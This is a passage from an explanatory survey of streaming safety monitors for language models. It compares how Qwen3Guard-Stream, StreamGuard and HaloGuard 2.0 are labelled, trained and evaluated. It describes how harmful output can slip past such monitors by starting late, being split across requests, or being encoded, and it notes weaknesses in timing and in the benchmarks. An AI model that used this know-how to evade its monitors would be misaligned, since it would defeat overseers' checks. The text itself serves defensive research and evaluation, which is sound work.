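# Back-loaded and fragmented harm against streaming monitors of language models

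## How a monitor reads an answer while it is being written

A large language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answers one small piece at a time. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for instructions to make a weapon, but a user who finds the right wording (a "jailbreak") can sometimes get around this training. Companies therefore tend to also run a classifier, a second program that checks the text for harmful content. A streaming monitor is a classifier that scores an answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The only part of the answer available to it is the prefix, the text written so far. Harmful content can get past the monitor if it starts late, is split into pieces that each look harmless, or is encoded.

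### One token at a time

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short words, parts of longer words, or punctuation marks. The model uses the prompt and the tokens written so far, $t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}$, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one of them as $t_i$, usually with some randomness, and the computation runs again with $t_i$ included. Chatbots normally send each token to the user's screen as it is produced, which is why their answers appear gradually.

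Because generation is random, the same prompt and prefix can lead to many different endings. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of an answer that opens by mentioning what one would first need to synthesise a compound. It could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure, but a monitor still has to score the opening.

### Why companies do not simply wait for the end

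The older practice is to classify the answer after it is finished. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) call this full detection in *From Judgment to Interference*. They explain that if the company shows tokens as they are generated, users can see harmful text before the classifier flags it. If the company withholds the answer until the classifier has finished, users have to wait with nothing to read. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) call the time between display and verdict the exposure window.

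An obvious shortcut is to repeatedly run a classifier built for finished answers on the growing prefix. This takes a lot of compute, because the classifier reprocesses all the text so far each time. It also worked badly when Li and colleagues tried it with classifiers built on Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models. The largest classifier passed 93% of harmless answers when it judged the whole text, but only 63% when it judged them prefix by prefix. The smaller ones lost less. The paper explains the weakness by saying that a classifier trained on complete texts will stop harmful answers late, but the errors in its own results are mostly false alarms. Apparently the classifier misjudges half-finished harmless answers because it was trained only on finished ones, and every extra prefix is another chance for a false alarm.

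### Scores, thresholds and the buffer

A monitor built for streaming avoids the reprocessing. It is usually a language model itself, with a small output layer that turns its internal state at each token into a number between 0 and 1. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $r$, the score at position $t$ is

$$p_t = p(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_t).$$

The monitor carries its internal state from token to token, so each new token takes one more step. Some monitors read only the answer. An exchange classifier is a monitor that judges the answer together with the request $x$ that prompted it.

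The simplest stopping rule is a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic that stops the output as soon as one token's score passes the threshold. The decision is final, since the rest of the answer never reaches the user.

A monitor cannot take back text that the user has already read. The onset of harm is the first point in an answer at which its content is harmful, and any text between the onset and the stop has leaked unless the application held it back. Lenin and colleagues advise a short buffer before display for the most severe kinds of content. Amazon's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says that, by default, its guardrails for streamed answers collect one or more chunks of text and scan them before passing them on, which adds some delay. The software that delivers the text matters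 as much as the classifier. Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders for red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to defeat the safeguard. One report looked at first like a complete success, but a programming error had let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

### Two unsafe scores in a row

If a monitor stops an answer the first time its score crosses a single threshold, longer answers are more likely to be stopped by mistake. Suppose each token of harmless text has a 1 in 1,000 chance of pushing the score over the threshold. A harmless 500-token answer then has a chance of $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 39%, of being stopped.

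The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a way to reduce false alarms called "debouncing", a term from electronics for ignoring the flicker of a switch. The monitor flags an answer at token $i$ only if tokens $i-1$ and $i$ both score as unsafe. This would cut the risk of a false alarm over 500 tokens from 39% to about 0.05% if false unsafe scores were independent, but neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context, so the real gain must be smaller.

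Because the rule needs two unsafe tokens before it fires, it flags a long harmful passage one token later, which hardly matters. In a very short answer, it can miss the harm entirely. Suppose someone asks which of two colleagues reported a manager, and the model replies with a first name. If the name is a single token, the rule can never fire. If it is two tokens, the rule can fire only on the second, and only if the first already scored as unsafe. The rule also misses harm that begins on the final token of a long answer.

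For their English-language monitor, Lenin and colleagues accept only rules that can flag harmful answers of one to three tokens. The rule they chose stops the stream if any one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. They say rules that require long runs of high scores do well on benchmarks, where short harmful answers are rare, so the averages don't show that these rules miss them. Their multilingual monitor also cannot flag a harmful answer of one or two tokens, because it needs three high scores in a row.

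Other designs make the same trade-off in different ways. Li and colleagues stop an answer after $k$ harmful tokens, whether or not they are adjacent. Raising $k$ increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) averages scores over 16 neighbouring tokens in training and uses a running average in operation, so that an isolated spike cannot end an answer.

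### Late, split and coded

A harmless stand-in makes the evasions easier to describe. Suppose the forbidden content is the name of the murderer in a new detective novel.

In back-loaded harm, the harmful part begins only after a stretch of harmless text. For example, an answer that spoils a murder mystery may discuss the setting for four paragraphs and name the murderer in the fifth. The prompt may show what is coming, if the user asked for the ending, but it may also be innocent. Lenin and colleagues describe an ordinary question about the toxicity of a pesticide whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. Until the harmful part begins, the text gives a monitor little to detect, except perhaps a change of direction. Li and colleagues discuss an answer that condemns poaching and then, at the word "However", turns to a guide for doing it. Their monitor responded to that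 turn. The rest of the conversation may contain no sign of the harm.

Fragmented harm is harm divided among passages, turns or conversations, none of which looks harmful alone. For example, a reader of a murder mystery asks who was in the house at midnight, then who stood to inherit, then whose alibi fails. No reply names the murderer, but together the three replies leave only one suspect. Deliberately splitting a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests is called a decomposition attack. Each prompt looks harmless, and so does each prefix (the part of an answer written so far). The evidence is in the rest of the conversation, or spread across several conversations if the user starts a new one for each question.

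An attacker can also split a request within a single prompt. Cunningham and colleagues report attacks that scatter the parts of a request through a long harmless document and tell the model to put them together. These attacks often become easier to spot once the model starts to answer, because the reassembly looks strange.

Harm is encoded when the harmful content is in a cipher, in code words or in metaphor. For example, a user proposes that every suspect go by the name of a flower, and the answer reveals that the tulip did it. Without the key to the code, the prefix is just a sentence about a tulip. The key is in the prompt or an earlier turn, which is the reason to give a monitor the request as well as the answer. Some codes are recognisable without a key. An attacker can also combine methods, and several of the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues describe both split the request and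 disguise the answer.

### What the score is supposed to mean

Monitors learn from examples, which need a label at every token. If the harm in a 200-token answer begins at token 150, the three common labeling methods don't all give the same label to the prefix that ends at token 50.

A boundary detector learns to detect whether the prefix has already become harmful. If an answer becomes harmful at token 150, tokens 1 to 149 are labeled "safe" and the rest "unsafe". Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming monitor in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, was trained on labels of this kind.

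Sharma and colleagues instead gave every prefix of an answer the label of the finished answer. If the finished answer is harmful, the prefix ending at token 1 is labelled "unsafe", as is the prefix ending at token 50.

A forecaster learns how likely the answer is to become harmful, given the prefix. To make the label for their monitor StreamGuard, Kavumba and colleagues take the prefix, have language models write several continuations of it, called rollouts, and let an existing safety classifier grade each completed text. The label is the average grade:

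$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} O(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\Vert\, \tilde y^{(m)}).$$

Here $y_{\le t}$ is the prefix, $\tilde y^{(m)}$ is the $m$-th of $M$ continuations, or rollouts, the double bar joins the two, and $O$ is the grade, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. Their main setup uses 16 rollouts. If the classifier grades 4 of the 16 rollouts from token 50 as 1 and the rest as 0, the label at that token is 0.25. The label does not depend on how the original answer actually ended. By token 149, one token before the onset, the prefix may make the harmful content easy to predict. If 15 of the 16 rollouts are then graded 1 and the other 0, the label is 0.94.

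A copied label can mark an innocent opening as unsafe, but it still carries information about how the answer is likely to end. Cunningham and colleagues consider two training answers that share the same harmless opening, only one of which later turns harmful. The opening is labelled 1 in one answer and 0 in the other, so the usual training objective pushes the monitor's score for it towards 0.5. In general, the objective pushes the score towards the share of training answers with that opening that turned harmful. A copied label is therefore a kind of noisy forecast from a single rollout, the one in the training set, and it depends on the mixture of harmful and harmless answers the developers collected.

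Cunningham and colleagues treat the 0.5 as an error because the opening is harmless, and they changed the objective so that positions the monitor scores as harmless contribute almost nothing to it. For a forecaster, 0.5 would be the right score. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what the score means, which accuracy figures can't settle. A stop based on a boundary score can be justified by pointing to existing text. A forecast can justify stopping before anything harmful appears, but stopping at 0.25 would cut off three harmless answers for every harmful one, if the rollouts resemble what the model would really have written.

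### Measuring whether, and measuring when

Recall is the share of harmful answers that a monitor flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that the monitor wrongly flags. None of these numbers contains a time.

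Kavumba and colleagues measure timing on 813 harmful answers from the Qwen Team in which annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence. The annotators marked sentences because people rarely agree on the exact token. An intervention is on time if the monitor first fires at or before the end of that sentence, late if it first fires afterwards, and missed if it never fires. A monitor that fired at the start of every answer would always be on time, so the on-time rate is meaningful only alongside a false positive rate.

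Suppose two monitors each judge 100 harmless answers and 100 harmful ones. Every harmful answer is 200 tokens long, turns harmful at token 150 and finishes its first harmful sentence at token 165. Both monitors flag 95 of the harmful answers and 5 of the harmless ones, so each has 95% precision and 95% recall. Of the harmful answers they catch, monitor A flags nearly all at token 155, while monitor B flags most at token 190.

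| | F1 | False positive rate | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 95% | 5% | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Monitor B | 95% | 5% | 20 | 75 | 5 |

Without a buffer, 40 of the 51 harmful tokens have been sent by token 190. The two monitors would rank equally on a benchmark that reports only F1.

Published evaluations blur the difference between detecting harm and detecting it in time. In one of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the classifier fires at any point in the answer, and they note that this may understate how often attackers succeed. Li and colleagues report that their monitor needs on average only the first 18% of an answer, but an answer can be harmful from its first word. Even the timing test of Kavumba and colleagues has limits. All 813 answers are harmful, so precision is 100% by construction and F1 depends only on recall, with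 a recall of 95.1% giving an F1 of 97.5%. In 91% of the answers, the marked sentence is the first one, so the test contains almost no back-loaded harm and a monitor can do well by reacting quickly.

It is unclear whether forecasting helps when the early text is harmless by design. It may help with back-loaded harm, because rollouts start from the prompt as well as the prefix. If the prompt tells the model to begin innocently and turn harmful later, many rollouts will follow that instruction and the label will be high from the start. Experiments are needed to show whether a trained monitor can learn to predict this turn or only learns to flag certain prompts. The other two kinds of harm seem harder to forecast, at least in theory. If a user has divided the harm among several answers, no likely continuation of any one answer is harmful, so even a perfect forecast for each is close to zero.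 If the harm is in code, the forecast can be no better than the classifier that graded the rollouts, and a classifier that cannot read the code will label them safe.

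## Boundary detection and forecasting compared in Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard

Kavumba and colleagues (2026) made the closest thing to a direct comparison between a boundary detector and a forecaster. They ran their forecaster, StreamGuard, on the same tests as Qwen3Guard-Stream, the boundary detector that the Qwen Team released in 2025. StreamGuard did better on most measures. But the two monitors are more alike than the labels "boundary" and "forecast" suggest, and the tests contain very little late harm, so it is not immediately clear what StreamGuard's lead means for back-loaded answers.

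### How Qwen3Guard-Stream finds the first unsafe token

Qwen3Guard has a generative version, which reads a finished text and writes out a verdict, and a streaming version, Qwen3Guard-Stream. Both start from the same Qwen3 language models, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard-Stream adds two small output layers. One classifies the user's prompt once, at its last token, and the other classifies the answer at every token. The classes are safe, unsafe and "controversial", which covers content that some policies allow and others forbid. The monitor counts controversial text as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

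To train the layer that reads answers, the Qwen Team had to know where in each harmful answer the harm begins, but their training data had only one label per answer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an automatic search for the missing position. For each token of an unsafe or controversial answer, several language models continue the prefix that ends there, and the generative Qwen3Guard grades each completed text. With $k$ rollouts, the token passes this test if

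$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[\text{text } j \text{ is unsafe or controversial}] \;\ge\; 0.85.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The team chose the 85% threshold after it agreed well with human annotators in pilot experiments.

So far this is a forecast, and it differs from StreamGuard's mainly in having a cut-off. The Qwen Team recognized that a harmless token can have mostly harmful continuations, because language models may go on to write something harmful whatever that token is. The team therefore had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judge whether the prefix alone was already unsafe, with instructions not to guess what comes next. The first token that meets both criteria is the boundary, and every token from there on takes the label of the whole answer.

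This procedure is boundary detection because it includes the judge. Once a prefix contains something harmful, every rollout from it contains the same harmful text, so an accurate grader would fail all of them and the 85% threshold would always be met. The rollouts can delay the boundary if the judge labels a prefix unsafe too early, but they can never move it earlier than the first prefix the judge labels unsafe. Without the judge, the same procedure would produce labels for a forecaster with a very high threshold.

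These labels describe the prefix rather than individual tokens. In one Qwen Team example, annotators marked the second of four sentences as the onset, and the fourth is ordinary safety advice. The training rule would label the tokens of that advice unsafe too, which seems right because ending with safety advice does not make a harmful answer harmless.

Li and colleagues had earlier labelled single words. Their Streaming Content Monitor, which stops an answer after $k$ harmful tokens, was trained on FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts with answers. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and the researchers then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences harmful and the prepositions and other function words harmless. This method is crude, but two subtler ones produced less reliable labels. During training, the monitor also gets some information about how the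 answer continues. A temporary output layer scores the finished answer, and an extra loss term, $-\log(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{tok}})$, penalises cases where the finished answer looks harmful ($c_{\text{hol}}$ is high) but no token does ($c_{\text{tok}}$, the highest token score, is low). Removing that term cut the largest monitor's F1 from 97.5% to 96.1%. Harmful words are spread roughly evenly through FineHarm's answers, so Li and colleagues think a monitor is unlikely to learn shortcuts based on position. But the even spread is weak evidence about when harm begins, because an answer that is harmful from start to finish also has evenly spread harmful words, and the monitor caught about half of the harmful answers within their first tenth.

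### What StreamGuard learns to predict

StreamGuard has no judge, and it keeps the fraction of harmful rollouts instead of cutting it off at a threshold. For a prompt $x$ and a prefix $y_{\le t}$, the quantity it tries to learn is the expected harmfulness of the completed answer,

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y}\big[\,O(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\Vert\, \tilde y)\,\big],$$

where $\tilde y$ is a random continuation and $O$ is the grade. Nobody can compute this exactly, because a prefix has far too many possible continuations, so the 16-rollout average $\hat v_t$ serves as an estimate. Four models write four rollouts each: Llama 3 with 8 and with 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and with 72 billion.

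The grader is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in strict mode. Both monitors therefore learned from labels derived from the same family of classifiers, and any kind of harm those classifiers fail to detect is probably missing from both sets of labels.

Training pushes the monitor's score $p_t$ towards the estimate $\hat v_t$. The standard loss for a score between 0 and 1 is cross-entropy, which accepts a fraction as a target as readily as a 0 or a 1:

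$$L_t = -\hat v_t \log p_t - (1-\hat v_t)\log(1-p_t).$$

For a fixed target, the cross-entropy loss is smallest at $p_t = \hat v_t$. If the target is 0.125, a score of 0.125 gives a loss of 0.38, while 0.01 gives 0.58 and 0.5 gives 0.69. Squared error is smallest at the same point. With either loss, the monitor does best when it outputs the probability it has learned without rounding it.

The detective novel from the previous section shows how the two kinds of label can differ. Suppose a reader asks what the book is like, and the only forbidden content is the murderer's name. For simplicity, both methods use 16 rollouts.

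| The prefix ends after | Harmful rollouts | Mean | Maximum | At least 85%? | Judge | Boundary label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a paragraph on the setting | 2 of 16 | 0.125 | 1 | no | safe | safe |
| "The alibis deserve a closer look" | 9 of 16 | 0.56 | 1 | no | safe | safe |
| "The murderer turns out to be" | 15 of 16 | 0.94 | 1 | yes | safe | safe |
| the name | 16 of 16 | 1 | 1 | yes | unsafe | unsafe |

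StreamGuard's default threshold is 0.5, and like Qwen3Guard-Stream it requires two high scores in a row. A forecaster that had learned the mean labels perfectly would allow the paragraph on the setting and intervene around the alibis, before anything has leaked, although 7 of the 16 continuations from there never name anyone. The boundary detector's labels stay "safe" until the name appears. In the third row the rollouts are almost unanimous, and the label stays "safe" only because the judge finds no name in the text.

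StreamGuard's rollouts are run only to prepare its training data. In use, it reads each new token once, as a boundary detector does. Kavumba and colleagues timed the 8-billion-parameter version at 9.5 milliseconds per token, on hardware where Llama 3 of the same size takes 9.8 milliseconds to generate one. The monitor only just keeps up with a model that small, but it easily keeps up with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which needs about 99 milliseconds per token.

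### Why not assume the worst?

The first row of the example looks like the start of a back-loaded answer. Two of the sixteen continuations are harmful, but the mean label allows all sixteen to proceed. A more cautious developer could label the prefix with the maximum grade, which is 1 if any continuation is harmful. Kavumba and colleagues tested the maximum, the median and the minimum.

| Label from the 16 grades | On time | Late | Missed | Output F1 | False positive rate |
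|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 81.9% | 4.5% |
| Maximum | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 79.0% | 6.8% |
| Median | 90.1% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 81.2% | 4.8% |
| Minimum | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 80.9% | 4.1% |

The timing figures come from the 813 harmful answers in QwenGuardTest, a public test collection, that have their first unsafe sentence marked. Output F1 is averaged over six benchmarks, and an answer counts as flagged if the monitor fires anywhere in it. The false positive rate comes from answers to XSTest, a set of prompts designed to catch excessive caution. Many of these prompts sound dangerous but aren't, so the rate is probably higher than it would be on ordinary conversations.

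Taking the maximum reduced misses from 4.9% to 3.8%, or about nine fewer among the 813 answers, but false positives rose by half and output F1 fell by almost three points. F1 dropped from 77.8% to 71.2% on the WildGuard benchmark but rose slightly on SafeRLHF.

The maximum also depends on how many rollouts the developer samples. If 2% of continuations are harmful, the chance that at least one of 16 rollouts is harmful is $1 - 0.98^{16}$, or about 28%. With 160 rollouts it is 96%. The maximum measures whether harm is possible, and enough sampling will turn up a harmful continuation after almost any opening. More rollouts make the mean less noisy but don't systematically raise it.

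How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens after it. The Qwen Team connected Qwen3Guard-Stream to CARE, a system that holds back 40 tokens of text and, when the monitor raises an alarm, rewinds and makes the model try again, up to five times. This raised a small Qwen model's share of safe answers, as judged by a much larger model, from 47.5% to 85.7%, and made users wait for 70 extra tokens on average. With rewinding, a premature alarm causes a short delay and perhaps a clumsier sentence, whereas with a hard stop the user loses the whole answer. Forecasters seem likely to gain the most from such a system, because their alarms can come while there is still harmless text to go back to. The developer could also set their threshold well below 0.5.

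### The lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream

Kavumba and colleagues compared the monitors at several sizes. Qwen3Guard-Stream is in strict mode here.

| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed | Output F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8B, built on Llama 3 | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 80.4% |
| StreamGuard, 0.6B, built on Qwen3 | 92.3% | 3.0% | 4.7% | 79.4% |
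| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6B | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 78.8% |

At 8 billion parameters, the forecaster StreamGuard leads Qwen3Guard-Stream by 1.5 points of output F1. About half of that lead comes from one benchmark, SafeRLHF, and Qwen3Guard-Stream is better on HarmBench, by 85.0% to 83.3%. StreamGuard closes roughly half the gap between Qwen3Guard-Stream and the generative Qwen3Guard of the same size, which has the advantage of reading each answer to the end and scores 83.6% in strict mode.

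The two large monitors differ in their base models and training data as well as their labels. StreamGuard's training data included examples from WildGuard, Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails, and three of the six output benchmarks are the test sets of those datasets. Some of StreamGuard's lead may come from familiarity with the style and definition of harm in those datasets.

Comparing the small monitors is fairer, because both are built on Qwen3 models of the same size. Of these two, the forecaster missed half as many harmful answers, with almost the same false positive rate on XSTest (7.2% against 7.1%). The training data still differ, and the forecaster was worse at judging prompts, with an F1 of 82.3% against 84.7%. But the result is decent evidence that labels made from averaged rollouts produce a good monitor, and Kavumba and colleagues made those labels without having to decide where the harm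 in any answer began.

The comparison is weaker evidence that forecasting makes alarms come earlier. The larger StreamGuard was late on 2.5% of the answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream on 2.2%. Each monitor was on time for between 97% and 98% of the harmful answers it caught. StreamGuard's better on-time rate comes entirely from catching about 24 answers that Qwen3Guard-Stream missed altogether. This is a useful improvement in recall rather than timing, but a boundary detector with better training data might achieve it too.

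The choice of measure also favours either boundary detection or forecasting. The Qwen Team reports an "exact hit rate" of about 86%, the share of answers in which the first flagged token falls inside the marked sentence. An alarm one sentence early counts as a miss on this measure but as a success on the on-time measure. A developer who thinks a monitor should react to existing text would prefer the exact hit rate, but it penalises early alarms from a monitor designed to anticipate harm.

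### Where the harm begins in the test

In about 740 of the 813 answers (91%), the marked sentence is the first one, so a monitor had only the prompt and a few words to forecast from. This probably explains why the late rates are so similar.

That leaves about 73 answers in which harm begins after the first sentence, too few to affect the totals much. A monitor that caught every first-sentence case on time and missed all the others would score 91%, which is more than Qwen3Guard-Stream's 89.9%. A version of StreamGuard with only 0.3 billion parameters was on time for 91.3% of the answers, but it also wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless answers on XSTest, so its score is at least partly due to flagging too readily. Even the 73 answers may not be seriously back-loaded, since harm that begins in the second sentence would count. The Qwen Team also discarded answers on which its annotators disagreed,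 and I would expect people to disagree about answers that become harmful gradually.

Late harm is also rare outside this collection. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), most unsafe answers turn harmful near the start, and few contain a substantial harmless stretch first. The report introduces SingStreamBench, a test set whose tiers include long, complicated harmless openings that lead into harmful text, harmless openings that continue harmlessly, and safe refusals of unsafe requests. A test of forecasting needs all three, because a monitor that flags every long preamble would score well if tested only on the first.

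QwenGuardTest also includes 569 harder samples that contain the model's reasoning before its final answer. Qwen3Guard-Stream detected the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of them, and the Qwen Team attributes the difficulty to the informal, unstructured style of the reasoning. The timing comparison with StreamGuard covers only the 813 answers without reasoning.

For StreamGuard's training datasets with long answers, Kavumba and colleagues also labelled the opening stretch densely and the rest more sparsely, because rollouts for long answers take a lot of compute. To check whether sparser labels reduce performance, they tested a version with labels at roughly every eighth token. It was on time for 93.1% of the answers, no worse than the main version. But any reduction would show up in answers that turn harmful late, and the test has hardly any of those.

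A larger gap is that StreamGuard's training data contain no forecasts for harmful answers to harmless prompts. Kavumba and colleagues made rollouts only for unsafe prompts, on the grounds that unsafe answers arise only from those. This mostly holds in FineHarm, which draws partly on the same WildGuard collection as StreamGuard's training data. There, 12,677 of the 12,837 harmful answers came from harmful prompts. The other 160 include the cases where the prompt gives no warning and a monitor has only the answer to go on.

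Neither team tested its monitor against an adaptive attacker, who changes each attempt based on which earlier ones were stopped. The Qwen Team warns that paraphrase, obfuscation and manipulated context may get past its monitor. *NExT-Guard* claims that streaming monitors trained on token-level labels overfit severely, which would make unfamiliar attacks more dangerous for both designs. Deliberate back-loading is an attempt to defeat the monitor, but fixed benchmarks test it on answers that nobody wrote for that purpose.

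### A forecast for which model?

StreamGuard's labels are averages over continuations by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If the monitor is used on a quite different model, its forecast can be accurate for those models but wrong for the one it monitors.

Suppose that after a certain prompt and opening, the rollout models turn harmful 1% of the time, because they usually refuse or lose track of the request. The guarded model, which an attacker has worked on for a week, turns harmful 90% of the time. The chance that none of 16 rollouts is harmful is $0.99^{16}$, or about 85%, so the label will usually be 0, even if it is the maximum over the rollouts. More rollouts would bring an averaged label closer to 0.01, which is the rollout models' rate of harm rather than the guarded model's.

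The choice of rollout models affects StreamGuard's performance even without an attacker. When Kavumba and colleagues used only the smaller Llama 3 for rollouts, StreamGuard was on time for 93.8% of the answers and missed 4.6%. When they used only the smaller Qwen2.5, it was on time for 85.9% and missed 7.8%, and its output F1 was 80.4%. That miss rate and F1 nearly match Qwen3Guard-Stream's, and the on-time rate is four points worse. StreamGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream therefore depends on which models generated the continuations it was trained on. A mixture of two models with 32 rollouts did worse than the mixture of four with 16, so the variety of models seems to matter more than the number of rollouts.

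Jailbreaks make this problem worse because they work by getting a model to do something it ordinarily wouldn't. The best attacks on one model may work poorly on four others. The age of the models also matters, because Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and a much stronger model can write competent instructions where they would write vague or mistaken ones that a grader might pass.

One remedy is for a company to sample rollouts from the model it intends to guard, and to include prompts that have already jailbroken it. The company would then need to renew the labels whenever the model changed. *FreoStream* (2026) starts from the same limitation, that a streaming monitor cannot see future tokens, but a monitor can only compensate for this by learning from collected continuations.

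### When the prompt gives the ending away

If a reader asks outright who the murderer is, the forecast can be high before the answer begins. This early warning is useful, but a classifier that reads only the prompt could give it too. The forecaster is worth having when the request is plainly bad and the model's reaction is uncertain. "I'd rather not spoil it" should lower the forecast to near zero, and "Certainly, let's begin with the house" should raise it. A prompt classifier can't use either sentence because it doesn't read the response, and a boundary detector shouldn't flag them because neither gives anything away. StreamGuard's training suits this case well because its rollouts all start from unsafe prompts.

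Rollouts also help with disguised requests, because they label a prompt by the responses it produces rather than by its wording. If four models read an innocent-seeming request and three of them produce harmful content, the label will be high even if no annotator would have suspected it. But rollouts are run only in training, and only for prompts that somebody had already marked unsafe. In use, StreamGuard has to rely on what it learned in training, and it may classify a request with a new disguise as ordinary.

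An innocent prompt doesn't help a forecaster in this way. If a reader asks about the novel's setting and the model gives away the solution five paragraphs later, almost every continuation of the opening is harmless, so the correct forecast of harm is close to zero and should stay there until the text begins to move toward the solution. A forecaster might then flag the harm a sentence earlier than a boundary detector if the text signals the shift, or a few words earlier if it doesn't.

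A forecaster could also do well on StreamGuard's training data by learning that unsafe prompts tend to have high labels and paying less attention to the answer. Lenin and colleagues supervise each unsafe answer token by token from the point where harm begins, to keep the model from judging the prompt instead of the answer. The false positive rate on XSTest doesn't establish whether StreamGuard relies on this shortcut, because most of the harmless answers there follow harmless prompts. Safe answers to unsafe prompts would be a better test, particularly long ones that open in the same way as harmful answers.

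Even a perfect forecaster cannot distinguish two answers to the same prompt until their texts diverge, so before then it must stop both or let both continue.

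## HaloGuard 2.0 and harm that begins in the middle of an answer

A good test of late harm therefore needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which turns harmful partway through. Lenin and colleagues built such a test for HaloGuard 2.0, a monitor that Astroware AI released in November 2026. This is probably the most direct published test of back-loaded harm. HaloGuard 2.0 is a boundary detector built on a Qwen language model with 0.8 billion parameters, a tenth the size of the largest StreamGuard. Its first version often raised the alarm well before the harm began, but it also raised many alarms when no harm followed, so the early alarms are weak evidence of forecasting.

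### Labels, weights and the stopping rule

Lenin and colleagues define the onset of harm as the first character of the earliest passage that makes an answer unsafe, and their labels switch from safe to unsafe there. If an answer declines a request and then fulfils it, the unsafe labels start where the answer begins to fulfil the request.

Most of the training answers had no label showing where the harm began, so a judge (presumably another language model) quoted the first unsafe passage and a text search located it in the answer. If two judges disagreed, the team left the answer out of the training loss, which probably removed some answers that turn harmful gradually.

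The training loss gives extra weight to the tokens around the onset, where the monitor has to change its verdict. For a label $y_t$ and a score $p_t$ at token $t$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{\sum_t w_t \,\mathrm{CE}(y_t, p_t)}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

CE is cross-entropy, the same loss that StreamGuard uses. In the first phase of training, the weight $w_t$ is 5 for the onset token and the 16 tokens on either side of it, and 1 for all the others. The extra weight applies only to answers with some harmless text before the onset. In a 200-token answer that turns harmful at token 150, the 33 tokens with a weight of 5 make up about half of the total weight (165 of 332).

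In use, the monitor stops an answer after one very high score or two fairly high scores in a row. The first condition is for harm that starts abruptly, and the second is for answers that drift into harm. Lenin and colleagues chose the two score thresholds that gave the best results on the same six benchmarks they report. But when they chose the thresholds on half of each benchmark and tested on the other half, the average F1 fell only from 83.6% to 83.3%.

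### How the first model came to judge the prompt

The first training set had 478,532 answers, of which 144,721 were unsafe. Only 3,122 of the unsafe answers, or 2.2%, had any safe text before the harm. Lenin and colleagues got most of their harmful answers from models with reduced safety training, and these models tend to answer immediately.

In the other 97.8% of unsafe answers, every token is labeled "unsafe". Sharma and colleagues get the same labels by copying the finished answer's verdict to every prefix. So although HaloGuard 2.0 is designed as a boundary detector, its first training set mostly taught it to guess from the prompt and the opening words whether an answer would be harmful. The extra weight near the onset could do little to change this. If every answer were 200 tokens long and every late onset came at token 150, the tokens near a late onset would carry about 0.5% of the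 total weight.

Even in the training set, the prompt alone would not have been a very good guide to whether an answer was unsafe. The set has 264,059 answers to harmful prompts, and at most 55% of them are unsafe. But it also has 94,455 refusals. If these were all replies to harmful prompts, a monitor that flagged every other answer to a harmful prompt could be right in up to 85% of its flags, and it would rarely need to read past the first sentence.

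The first model's results on HarmBench fit this explanation. The benchmark has 400 answers to harmful requests, half of them safe. The model flagged 84.5% of the unsafe answers and none of the safe ones, which would be very hard to do from the requests alone. It probably recognised refusals. Lenin and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they write that the model judged the prompt instead of the answer.

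A monitor that took this shortcut and mainly judged prompts would stop a great many harmless answers, because most models refuse most harmful requests. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven openly available models. About half of the prompts were labelled "malicious", but only 3.7% of the 41,944 answers were harmful. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven. Many of the malicious labels mark attempts to override a model's instructions rather than requests for dangerous content, which accounts for part of the gap between labels and harmful answers.

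How common late harm is depends heavily on how one defines its onset. In *Kelp* (2025), which describes another streaming monitor, a language model looked for the first harmful word in each answer and found one among the first ten words in only 1.25% of answers. This seems to contradict the 97.8% in HaloGuard's data, but the two papers use different datasets and different definitions of onset. If revealing a murderer is forbidden, for example, an answer might contain a sentence that begins "The person who did it, as the detective finally realises, is". HaloGuard could place the onset at the first letter of that sentence, because the whole sentence belongs to the passage that reveals the murderer, while the first forbidden word comes only after "is". By the word-based definition, nearly every harmful answer starts late, but few contain the long harmless stretch that makes back-loading difficult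 to catch.

### One prompt, two answers

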